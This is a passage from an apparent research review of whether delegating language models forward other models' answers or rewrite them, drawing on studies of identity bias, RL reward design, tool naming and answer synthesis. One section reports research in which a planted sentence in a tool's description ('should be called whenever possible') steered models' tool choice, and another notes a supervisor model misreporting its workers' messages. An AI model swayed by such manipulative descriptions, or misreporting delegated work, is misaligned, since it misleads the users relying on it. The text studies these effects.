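
The nearest existing test comes from research on debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of the same model do this. Each copy saw its own previous answer and that of one other copy, with labels showing whose was whose in only one of the two versions. Because all the answers came from the same model, another copy's answer was on average as good as the model's own.

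Choi and colleagues looked at cases where the two answers differed. They call the share in which the model adopted its peer's answer conformity (C), and the share in which it kept its own obstinacy (O). The effect of the labels is then

$$\text{identity bias} = (C - O)_{\text{labelled}} - (C - O)_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

A positive identity bias means that the labels moved the model towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means that they moved it towards its own. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could see the labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 53.1 per cent of disagreements on school mathematics problems and kept its own in 40.7 per cent, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. Without the labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 41.4 per cent and kept its own in 51.0 per cent, a difference of −9.6 points. The identity bias is the first difference minus the second, or 22 points towards the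 peer.

In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model favoured the peer, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. A general preference for one's own answers would produce the opposite result. This needn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who compared showing a model its own answer with hiding it, whereas Choi and colleagues' models could see their own answer in both versions. Seeing its own answer may strengthen a model's commitment to it, while learning that a peer disagrees may weaken that commitment by more.

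The other source's label may matter too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) kept advice the same while changing its supposed source, and found that models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models. The wording of a tool description could therefore change how readily a model adopts an answer from a model it delegates to.

None of these studies let a model choose between forwarding a text and writing its own, so an experiment on delegation would need to add that choice. Researchers could collect a fixed set of delegated answers, half of them correct, and give a delegating model the same answers under four conditions. They would label each answer as either the model's own earlier attempt or another model's work, and present it with or without the delegating model's own draft in view.

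Researchers could use Kumaran and colleagues' method of hiding answers here. The model would write a draft every time, and the researchers would either leave it in the context or blank it out. They would know the model's initial answer and confidence in all four conditions, and only whether the model could see its draft would change. They would also have to read or restrict the model's later reasoning, since the model could write a new draft there.

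The possible causes lead to different predictions about whether the model forwards the text, rewords it or changes its content:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Preference for one's own authorship | The model forwards the text more often when the label describes it as its own |
| Choice-supportive bias | The model changes the content more often when it can see a draft that disagrees |
| General habit of writing | The model seldom forwards the text in any condition but usually keeps its content |

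Testing for a preference for familiar wording would require one more comparison. The researchers could have the delegating model paraphrase the delegated answers, as Mahbub and Feng did with their judges. If it later forwarded the paraphrases more often than the originals, regardless of which model was labelled as the author, the wording would matter more than the supposed author.

Because of Khullar and colleagues' result, the researchers should also vary where the delegated text appears. Labelling a text as the model's own may have little effect if the text still appears as a tool result, even when the model strongly favours its own writing. Placing the same text in the model's own earlier turn would be a stronger test.

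## The view that training and tool design produce the habit

A delegating model could rewrite every answer it receives without preferring its own. Developers train models on conversations that normally end with a reply the model has written, so models may hardly ever have practised forwarding another model's text through a function call. xRouter's training could have changed this, but its reward probably didn't favour forwarding an answer over rewriting it.

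### Selection and synthesis earn the same reward

Under xRouter's formula, R = R_binary × (K − λC), a correct answer earns a reward of K − λC and a wrong one earns nothing. Qian and colleagues define C as the total cost of all model invocations, which they calculate by adding the token prices of calls to external models and fixed overheads for things such as formatting. The tokens that the small delegating model writes itself therefore add nothing to C.

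The README in Qian and colleagues' code release sets K to 1 and λ to 2. Suppose the router sends the algebra problem to GPT-5, the call has a normalised cost of 0.1, and GPT-5 answers correctly. If the router selects that answer, it earns 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If it instead writes 400 tokens of its own and reaches the same solution, it also earns 0.8. The two rewards stay equal under a heavier cost penalty. With λ at 5, for example, both are 0.5.

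The model card gives a different formula, quality minus λ times normalised cost, and the README repeats it. The two versions compare as follows, if quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Outcome | Reward in the paper | Reward in the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, correct | 1 | 1 |
| Direct answer, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Selection or synthesis after a call costing 0.1, correct | 0.8 | 0.8 |
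| Selection or synthesis after a call costing 0.1, wrong | 0 | −0.2 |

The model card's version penalises a failed delegation more than a failed direct answer, so it would discourage the router from delegating questions that even GPT-5 might get wrong. But it still treats selection and synthesis alike, so the discrepancy matters much more for how often the router delegates than for what it does with the reply.

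The equal-reward argument relies on the paper's definition, which does not count the router's own tokens in C. The argument would fail if the reward code, in `async_dapo.py`, did count them.

Even if tokens are free, selection and synthesis can earn different rewards if one produces correct answers more often. Suppose selection gives a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and synthesis 89 per cent, because the router occasionally miscopies a number when rewriting. Selection then earns 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 more on average. Each individual reward is either 0 or 0.8, so such a small difference would be detectable only over a great many training attempts. Synthesis could also earn more than selection, for example if the router corrects some errors or puts answers into the form the grading program expects.

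### Why training seldom reinforces a rare action

Qian and colleagues trained the router with DAPO, an algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

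If the router had a 1 per cent chance of selecting on each attempt, and training compared eight attempts at a time, about 92 per cent of groups (0.99⁸) would contain no selection. In those groups, training could not compare selection with synthesis. These numbers are illustrative, since Qian and colleagues do not report the actual rate.

Most of the other groups contain one selection and seven other attempts. If all eight attempts made the same call and got the answer right, each earns 0.8, which is also the average, so training pushes none of them up or down. If some attempts were wrong, training reinforces a correct selection and every correct synthesis equally.

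A small price on the router's own tokens would change this. In the group where all eight attempts are correct, the single selection would now be slightly cheaper than the rest. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the selection would score about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, however small the saving was. The price would have much less effect in groups where the attempts called different models, because the difference in cost between a GPT-5 call and a GPT-5-nano call would be much larger than the saving from a shorter reply.

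Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express the same idea in a general form. They show that the change in any trait of a model's outputs during training follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here T could be the share of attempts that end in selection. For each attempt, s is 1 if it ends in selection and 0 otherwise, and ω is the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If selections become 10 per cent more likely in one step, a selection rate of 30 per cent rises to 33 per cent, a rate of 1 per cent rises only to 1.1 per cent, and a rate of zero does not change.

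Training can also make a trait more common even if the reward ignores it, as long as the trait tends to occur in attempts that score well. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a small simulated system, where an unrewarded trait became more common when it correlated positively with action quality and less common when it correlated negatively. They also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included hints from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. Their equation for how training changes such traits closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

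In xRouter's training, a correct direct answer earns the highest reward. Qian and colleagues also added chit-chat and simple factual questions to the training data so that the router would learn when to answer alone. These rewards reinforce writing its own replies, and the router might continue to do so after a delegated answer arrives, though nobody has tested this.

### How rare is too rare

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how an action's initial probability limits the effect of reinforcement learning on it. They rewarded models for producing a film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates" and the words that follow it. Before this, they further trained some of the models on examples that included the quotation and left the others unmodified.

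| Probability of the quotation | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | With examples, before | With examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

"Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so was never rewarded for it. After seeing examples, even the smallest model learned it almost perfectly. The starting probability of producing the quotation evidently mattered much more than model size.

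There is no fixed threshold, however. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model xRouter is built on, to solve a single problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The model's success rate started at 3.9 per cent, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate for the quotation, but reached only 10.2 per cent. When they first trained it on the correct answer, its success rate started at 26.6 per cent and reached 85.9 per cent.

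Selection is harder to train than either of these targets. Clay and colleagues rewarded only the quotation, whereas xRouter's reward gives selection no advantage over a correct synthesis. Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit for intermediate steps raised the success rate on the competition problem to 92.2 per cent without any examples. Partial credit would be hard to apply to selection, which is a single short function call with no intermediate steps to reward.

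### Qian and colleagues' difficulties in training the router

Qian and colleagues hoped their router would switch models in response to intermediate results, query several models in parallel and refine answers across them. It did none of this and settled into simple patterns. They suspect that reinforcement learning explores too little to find complicated strategies when a simple one already works reasonably well.

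Qian and colleagues switched off parallel and chained calls, apparently in training as well as in testing, so the router can hardly have learned to coordinate several models. This may explain some of the disappointing results, but it doesn't explain why the router rarely selects a delegated answer, because it needs only one to do so.

The results also depended heavily on the starting model. In early trials, Qwen2.5-7B learned to route questions, but the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not. The newer Qwen3-4B kept reasoning at length about problems instead of calling another model, even after training intended to make it delegate. Qian and colleagues think its earlier training had made particular patterns of reasoning too hard to change.

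Qwen3-4B's behaviour supports the idea that the effects of earlier training can persist despite a later reward. But it could also support the view that models prefer to construct their own answers, since Qwen3-4B seems to prefer further reasoning to asking for help. The trials don't show which explanation is right. They also concern the decision to delegate, which a model makes before it has a delegated answer to accept or rewrite.

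Qian and colleagues recommend that developers train future routers on examples of varied routing behaviour before refining them with reinforcement learning. They propose this for elaborate strategies, but Clay and colleagues' results suggest that it would help with any action the model almost never takes.

### Why untrained models seldom select either

xRouter's reward can't explain why the untrained models also seldom selected, since they never received it. At most, it explains why the trained router didn't learn to select more often. If training is responsible for the untrained models' habit, it must be the training they had before Qian and colleagues used them.

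*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports findings that fit this. The changes reinforcement learning made inside the models were small and gradual, and mainly affected features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly, without reinforcement learning, recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out behaviour that a model already has, a router would probably inherit its way of ending a conversation from its base model.

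Ordinary tools are a plausible source of the habit. A weather tool might return a temperature, a wind speed and a code for "light rain", which the model has to turn into a sentence. Most tools return material of this kind, such as search results, database rows or error messages, so in examples of tool use the right last step is nearly always a reply in the model's own words. A delegated answer also reaches the model as the result of a tool call. Although it is already a finished reply, a model that has learned to follow tool results with its own text will probably do so here too.

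The strength of this effect depends on how often tool-use training data includes examples of forwarding. No published count seems to exist. Developers of the leading models rarely release such data, so the argument relies on how tools usually work.

The closest evidence comes from another system in which a model can return stored text. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a model worked through very long documents by writing code that could call other models on parts of the text and store the results as variables. The model could finish by writing out its answer or, much as in selection, by naming a variable whose contents the program then returned.

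In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected as training examples, 16 per cent of turns misused the command for a written answer and 13 per cent misused the command for naming a variable, which returns stored text. Models seem to struggle with unfamiliar ways of finishing a task, but returning stored text caused no more errors than writing an answer out, which counts against the idea that forwarding is especially hard. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the system, found a similar confusion, with the model Kimi K2 often returning a block of Python code to the user instead of the answer.

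Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 example runs. This was enough to make it noticeably better at working in an unfamiliar system, and its scores on four tasks rose by a median of 28.3 per cent. But the examples also taught it how to divide up a document and when to call other models, so the gain can't be attributed to better endings alone.

### The names and descriptions of tools

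A model chooses among its tools by their names and descriptions, and small changes to these can have large effects. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed that small models often call tools that don't exist, apparently because they generate names like those in their training data. To find more familiar names, the researchers gave a model a tool's description and had it suggest 32 names. They then renamed the tool to the suggestion most similar to the others.

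The new names reduced calls to non-existent tools by 80 per cent. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool in 55.2 per cent of cases, up from 49.5 per cent. On another, it correctly identified that no suitable tool was available in 88.2 per cent of cases, up from 78.3 per cent. These gains are useful, but too small to make a rare action common.

A tool's description can greatly affect how often a model uses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one tool's description saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool correctly in 66.9 per cent of cases and the other in 8.5 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 78.3 and 10.5 per cent.

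Even the order of the tools had an effect. When the two tools had identical descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B used the one listed first in 76.7 per cent of cases and never correctly used the one listed second.

The same sentence would not necessarily make selection seven times as common. Faghih and colleagues' models chose between two tools, whereas a router that has received an answer chooses between using a tool and writing a reply. The added sentence also moved calls from one tool to the other without increasing overall tool use. Qwen2.5-7B used at least one of the tools correctly in about 75 per cent of cases with the sentence and 77 per cent when the descriptions were identical. There may have been little room for an increase, though, because every question in the test required a tool.

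xRouter's own tool may have an unhelpful name. Qian and colleagues call it `select_response`, and their README presents it as a way to compare the responses of several models. In their experiments, the router usually had only one response, and "select" is an odd word for accepting the only answer available. A model that read the name and description literally might conclude that the tool was meant for some other situation.

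LangChain gave its forwarding tool a more direct name, `forward_message`. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o supervised several customer-service agents and could use the tool to pass on their messages. The tool reduced errors caused by GPT-4o paraphrasing agents incorrectly, so GPT-4o must have used it at least some of the time, without any special training. Fu-Hinthorn does not report how often. The task, as well as the name, may have encouraged GPT-4o to forward messages, because a customer-service agent's messages are already addressed to the customer.

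### Testing the explanation

The effect of wording would be the easiest to test, because it requires no training. Researchers could give an untrained Qwen model the same delegated answers and vary how the tool is presented, by changing its name to something like `forward_answer_to_user`, moving it to the top of the list, or stating in its description that it also works with a single answer. If the model then selected much more often, xRouter's low rate would partly reflect how Qian and colleagues presented the tool.

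Researchers could test the role of training by training four versions of the router. One would repeat the original set-up, one would add a price for the router's own tokens, one would start with demonstrations of selection, and one would combine the price with the demonstrations. Qian and colleagues suggest storing the downstream models' responses in advance to make training cheaper and more stable. Stored responses would also give all four versions the same delegated answers. The researchers should report selection as a share of the cases where the router had an answer to select, and check whether accuracy changed.

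If the equal-reward argument is right, adding only the price should have little effect as long as the router almost never selects a delegate's answer, because few groups of attempts would contain a selection to reinforce. Adding only demonstrations should raise the selection rate at the start, and reinforcement learning should then leave it roughly unchanged, unless selection and synthesis differ in accuracy. With both changes, the selection rate should keep rising during reinforcement learning.

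If the router with both changes still seldom selected delegated answers, even though they were as accurate as its own versions, that would count against the explanation. If it selected them more often, that would show that developers can change the habit, but the result would be harder to interpret because training might also overcome a real preference for one's own answers. To rule that out, researchers would also have to vary whether the router believes it wrote the delegated answer.

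## The view that writing a new answer is often more accurate

Whatever its cause, rewriting may produce better answers. A delegating model that only selects among the answers it receives can do no better than the best of them. If it writes a new answer instead, it can correct an error or combine the correct parts of several answers, but it can also make a correct answer wrong.

*Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) illustrates the limit on selection with a question whose correct answer is the list A and C. One model answers A and B, and another answers B and C. Selecting either answer gives half of the correct list, however good the judge is. Merging them gives A, B and C, which includes both correct items and one wrong one.

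Their real results show the same trade-off. On 83 list questions from BioASQ, a yearly contest in biomedical question answering, a program that merged lists from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 found 65.3 per cent of the correct items, compared with 64.4 per cent for the best single model. But on F1, a measure that also penalises wrong items, the merged lists scored lower than GPT-5.5 alone, at 61.9 compared with 65.2.

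### The balance of repairs and damage

Suppose a downstream model's answers are right in a share a of cases, and the delegating model rewrites all of them. It turns a share r of the wrong answers into right ones (the repair rate) and a share d of the right answers into wrong ones (the damage rate). The right answers that survive make up a(1 − d) of all cases, and the repaired ones make up (1 − a)r. Accuracy after rewriting is therefore

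$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r$$

If the delegating model had passed every answer on, accuracy would have stayed at a. Subtracting a from both sides shows that rewriting wins when

$$(1-a)r > ad$$

Suppose a model repairs 20 per cent of wrong answers and damages 3 per cent of right ones. If 60 per cent of the delegated answers are right, rewriting raises accuracy to 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.662. If 90 per cent are right, accuracy falls slightly, to 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.893. Rewriting therefore helps only when the downstream model's accuracy, a, is below r/(r + d), where r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate. Here that threshold is about 0.87, and above it rewriting does harm.

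Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same relation for models that revise their own answers. They took the distinction between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) and worked out what happens when a model revises repeatedly. Accuracy converges on r/(r + d), the level at which a single rewrite makes no difference. With the rates above, repeated rewriting would bring accuracy to about 87 per cent whether it started at 60 or 90. In experiments with eight models and eight benchmarks, the accuracy curve they predicted from one round of revision closely matched the one they measured over five rounds.

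The theory treats r and d as constant, which is doubtful for delegation. A strong downstream model mostly fails on hard questions, and a weaker delegating model is unlikely to get those right. The repair rate r would then fall as the downstream model improves, so rewriting would stop being worthwhile sooner than it would if r were fixed.

### Picking and writing from the same candidates

The closest comparison of the two methods is in *ODSA*, where Meng and Zhang tested their system against simpler ones. They had a model attempt each problem several times, then called the same model once more, either to name the attempt most likely to be correct or to write a new answer. Both versions used the same attempts and instructed the model to work through the problem itself.

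The tests used 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and 50 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Meng and Zhang ran all the tests three times. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Single attempt | Picking | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7 ± 4.2 | 37.3 ± 5.0 | 60.7 ± 4.6 |
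| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 ± 3.1 | 53.3 ± 5.0 | 52.7 ± 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 74.7 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3 ± 3.1 | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 90.0 ± 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7 ± 1.2 | 88.0 ± 3.5 | 90.0 ± 3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7 ± 1.2 | 99.3 ± 1.2 | 98.7 ± 2.3 |

Gemma's gap of 23 points on Humanity's Last Exam comes largely from a formatting problem, so it supports writing a new answer less strongly than its size suggests. Gemma often replied in prose instead of giving only the number of an attempt, and the program took the first number in the text as Gemma's choice. This also explains how picking could do worse than a single attempt. Meng and Zhang mention the problem only for Humanity's Last Exam, but Gemma's picks also scored below a single attempt on LiveCodeBench.

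Without Gemma, writing has no clear advantage. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS got 80 of its 150 runs right by picking and 79 by writing, while DeepSeek got 112 right by picking and 104 by writing. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS got three more runs right by writing than by picking, and DeepSeek got one fewer. Averaged over these four comparisons, picking improved on a single attempt by 5.7 points and writing by 4.5.

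These differences are too small to establish that picking is better either. With 50 questions, each question is worth 2 points. The standard deviations measure how much the scores varied when the models repeated the same 50 questions, so they don't account for chance in which questions were drawn. Three models, one of which had trouble with the reply format, are also too few to show that stronger models should pick and weaker ones should write, as DeepSeek's results might suggest. The experiment does show that the format matters a great deal. A delegating model that can't reliably name an answer will do better by writing one, even if its judgement is good.

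### Repairing an answer and solving the problem again

When a model reads several wrong answers and then writes a correct one, it may have combined useful steps from them, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem itself. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving the same model the same problem without the earlier answers.

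The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the 60 problems came from two mathematics competitions held in 2025. Farmanfarmaian assembled sets of four earlier solutions and grouped the sets by how many solutions were correct:

| Correct solutions among the four | New answer after reading them | New answer without reading them | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
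| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

In the top row, all four solutions were wrong, so selecting one could not have given a right answer. The model still solved 15.5 per cent of these problems after reading the solutions, which shows that repair happens. But it would have solved nearly twice as many without seeing them. When it wrote a wrong answer after reading them, that answer matched one of the four in 85 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the competition. Without reading them, it arrived at one of the same wrong answers in 37 to 51 per cent of cases.

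The model also wrote much less after reading the solutions, about 1,700 tokens on average compared with 8,300, probably because it relied on them and did less work of its own. That may partly explain its lower accuracy. A long and distracting context could also be part of the cause, because solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy too, by 16 points compared with a fresh attempt.

Qwen3-4B can combine partial results when the task is simple enough. Farmanfarmaian made problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. The model found the sum 76.7 per cent of the time when it read the full solutions, and never when it saw only their final answers. How often it does anything similar on real competition problems remains unknown.

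When two or more solutions were correct, taking the most common answer scored higher than writing a new one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. When exactly one was correct, writing a new answer scored higher than a fresh attempt, but that difference wasn't significant either. Farmanfarmaian also cut every solution off at its first answer, which removed any later corrections. For delegation, the most useful lesson is that the repair rate r should be compared with how often the delegating model could solve the same questions alone. A model that repairs 15 per cent of wrong answers seems to add something, but if it could have solved 28 per cent of those questions alone, seeing the delegated answers made it less accurate.

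A new answer may also contain little new material. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that synthesised answers are often effectively copies of one of the inputs. It also reports that models trained to select can do as well as those that synthesise.

### Combining answers from different models

Mathematics problems usually have one short answer, so a model can rarely combine parts of different candidates. Translations and long reports offer more to combine. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* by Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), a large model called Command A read five candidate answers and wrote a new one. For comparison, a reward model, which scores answers, picked the best of the same five.

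Writing a new answer did better than picking a candidate on most of the tasks. On translations from English, it did better in every language Khairi and colleagues tested. They also identified the best of the five candidates by comparing each with a reference translation. In German, Russian and Chinese, the new translation scored higher than that candidate, so even a perfect judge could not have matched it by picking.

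A model can evidently make good use of answers it could not have produced itself. On geography questions in five languages, Command A alone got 40.5 per cent right, the lowest score of the five models that supplied candidate answers. The best of the five got 48.9 per cent. Picking one of the candidates for each question gave 49.8 per cent, while having Command A write a new answer from all five gave 58.6 per cent.

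The advantage of writing a new answer over picking one depended on the model's size, the variety of the candidates and the task. Smaller models were better at rating the candidates than at writing a new answer from them, and only larger models wrote good combined answers without special training. When the candidates came from five different models, new answers beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in 65.4 per cent of comparisons, against 61.0 per cent for picked answers. When all five candidates came from DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 59.0 and 58.9 per cent. Results on school mathematics were mixed.

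Khairi and colleagues also found no evidence that Command A favoured its own candidate when writing a new answer, though it did slightly favour the candidates it read first. If other models behave the same way, self-preference is a poor explanation for the answers that synthesis produces.

A year later, *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested synthesis on 100 research questions that called for long answers. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered without searching the web. Grok 4.6 then organised their claims into notes, and a second call to Grok wrote the final answer from the notes. A separate model scored the answers against a detailed list of criteria for each question.

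| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Grok writing from the three answers in one call | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| Grok writing from notes on the three answers | 71.0 |
| Best of the three answers on each question | 72.4 |

Grok improved a lot by using the other models' answers, but the result was no better than returning Claude's answer every time. The half-point difference was well within the margin of error. Synthesis also scored lower than the perfect selector in the last row, which no real system can use because it requires knowing the scores in advance.

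Grok's final answer met 99.1 per cent of the criteria that all three source answers had met, 85.7 per cent of those that two had met, and 51.1 per cent of those that only one had met. Synthesis therefore lost nearly half of the points that only one model made, which are the main reason to combine answers. Grok rarely added a point of its own, and met only 2.3 per cent of the criteria that none of the three answers had met.

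In another experiment, writing a new answer did much worse than picking an existing one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, gave 42 tasks to a team of different models and compared the results with a single answer from Claude Opus. When a panel of judge models picked the team's best answer, the team's win rate was 0.81. When a model blended the answers into a new one, the win rate was 0.18, and the judges did not prefer the blended answer on any of the 42 tasks. Part of the gap is circular, because judges that took part in the picking also scored the results. With independent judges, the win rates shrank by 53 to 67 per cent, but picking still did better than blending.

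Maryanskyy and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of a team's answers, O the expected quality of its best answer, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect choice. The expected quality of the selected answer is

$$Q = sO + (1-s)M$$

If the strongest model has an average quality of μ, then asking a mixed team is better than always using that model only when

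$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

Suppose a team's answers average 60 points, its best answer to each question averages 70, and the strongest model alone averages 65. The selector then needs a skill above 0.5 to beat the strongest model. A delegating model can therefore do worse by calling several models and selecting among their answers than by calling the best model every time.

Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that a blended answer has about the average quality of its sources, which corresponds to s = 0. That fits their data, but Khairi and colleagues' translations were sometimes better than the best source. The two experiments used different models, tasks and judges, so it's unclear which difference explains the results. The instructions to the writer may be one reason, since Khairi and colleagues found in early trials that the writer needed to be told to discard the worst parts as well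 as use the best ones.

### How well models pick

Selecting an existing answer approaches its maximum possible accuracy only if the model can recognise the best one, so the case for writing a new answer is stronger when the model's judgement is weaker. Galat and Rizoiu test that judgement by checking whether a judge that chooses among several models' answers scores higher than always returning the same model's answer. Their judge failed this test on two types of question from the 2025 BioASQ set. It scored 0.672 on questions with a short factual answer, compared with 0.678 for the best single model, and 0.459 on summaries, compared with 0.465. The differences are tiny, but a judge that reads every answer should produce some gain.

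*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of the work of research agents, which are models that search for evidence and write reports. The researchers planted one flaw in a copy of a sound piece of work and had each judge score both versions. A judge succeeded only if it scored the sound version strictly higher. The best success rates were 45.7 per cent for flaws in reasoning, 54.5 per cent for flaws in tool use and 47.5 per cent for flaws in the final report.

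Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50 per cent means that judges often gave both versions the same score, not that they did worse than guessing. Success rates fell further when a judge had to find the sound version among four to seven flawed ones, a task that resembles choosing among many delegated answers. Scoring the work piece by piece raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning flaws from 37.1 to 55.7 per cent. However, the planted flaws were small by design, and real candidate answers often differ more.

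A selector can also have a high success rate but improve little on random choice. In *GRACE* (2026), a system for questions about tables of data, the selector chose a correct candidate 86.3 per cent of the time when there was one. But most candidates were correct, so random choice would have been right in 62.9 per cent of all cases. The selector was right in 66.9 per cent, and a perfect one would have been right in 77.6 per cent. The selector therefore gained 4 of the 14.7 percentage points available, a skill of about 0.27 on Maryanskyy and colleagues' scale.

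Other results are more favourable to picking. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks, the answers a judge picked from 4 candidates scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and those picked from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The average candidate did not improve, so the gain came from the picking. A separate, larger model graded the results, which avoids the circularity in Maryanskyy and colleagues' main comparison.

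Picking an answer is easiest when a program can test the candidates. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a method that runs candidate programs, groups those that behave alike and chooses one from the largest group. The method failed to choose a correct program when one was available on only 1.5 to 2.7 per cent of problems. In nearly all its other failures, none of the candidates was correct, so better selection could add almost nothing. Synthesis could help only by producing a correct program from incorrect ones.

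### When there is only one answer

Most of these experiments gave the model several answers to combine, while xRouter's delegating models probably had only one in most cases. Writers gained a lot from other models' answers on the geography questions and in Wu and colleagues' reports, but they were drawing on knowledge spread over several sources. A delegating model with a single answer can correct it only with what it knows or can work out itself, and Grok's 2.3 per cent suggests that writers seldom add much beyond their sources.

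The repair and damage condition is hard to meet when the downstream model is strong. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got 89 per cent of the AIME-24 problems right. If its delegated answers were equally good, a delegating model would need a repair rate more than eight times its damage rate to improve on them, since 0.89/0.11 is about 8.1. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that spoiled 1 per cent of GPT-5's correct solutions would have to fix over 8 per cent of the problems GPT-5 had failed. That seems optimistic for such a small model, although it may catch an occasional slip in arithmetic.

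*ODSA* includes a comparison close to the case of one answer. A model wrote a draft, criticised it in a new call and then answered again with the criticism in view. This gave lower accuracy than a single attempt in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-OSS fell from 45.3 to 39.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 86.7 to 79.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The only score to improve was Gemma's on Humanity's Last Exam, which rose from 42.7 to 44.7 per cent.

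DeepSeek's programs are the clearest case, because 98.7 per cent of its single attempts were correct and only 95.3 per cent were correct after revision. If its drafts were as good as its single attempts, revision broke at least 3.4 per cent of the correct drafts. A delegating model might do better when revising another model's answer, since different models don't always make the same mistakes. It might also do less damage if it only rewords the answer instead of looking for faults.

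Models that delegate fact lookups seem to correct few wrong answers and spoil few right ones. In *Lost in Delegation*, about three quarters of the answers on older facts were right, and models challenged roughly one in ten wrong answers and three in a thousand right ones. If every challenge changed the outcome, r would be 0.1 and d would be 0.003, and accuracy would rise from 75 to about 77 per cent. The real gain must be smaller, because models sometimes question an answer and then use it anyway, and the calculation leaves out copying errors.

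Rewriting a single answer can still make it more useful. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote 256 replies that other models had given after working on a task, and the share of unusable replies fell from 52 to 36 per cent. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 had written that "read_file" cuts text off at about 8,000 characters, and the new version explained that "read_file" was the tool for viewing files.

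The rewriting model had the full record of the work, so it could look up what an unexplained name meant. A delegating model often receives only the final answer, but it also has the user's request, so it can put a correct but badly worded answer into terms the user will understand. A comparison that only counts correct answers doesn't measure this improvement.

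## The view that passing the answer on is cheaper and more faithful

If a delegated answer is already correct and suits the user, writing it out again takes time and money and may introduce mistakes. Qian and colleagues argue that selecting an answer is "potentially more energy-efficient" than synthesizing one because it avoids the computation and reasoning that synthesis needs, but they didn't measure the energy use of either. LangChain's developers added a forwarding tool because their supervisor kept misreporting what its workers had written.

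### What selection saves

The delegating model has to read the delegated answer whether it synthesizes or selects, so the two methods differ only in what it writes afterwards. Synthesis means writing the whole answer out again, while a selection call takes a few dozen tokens.

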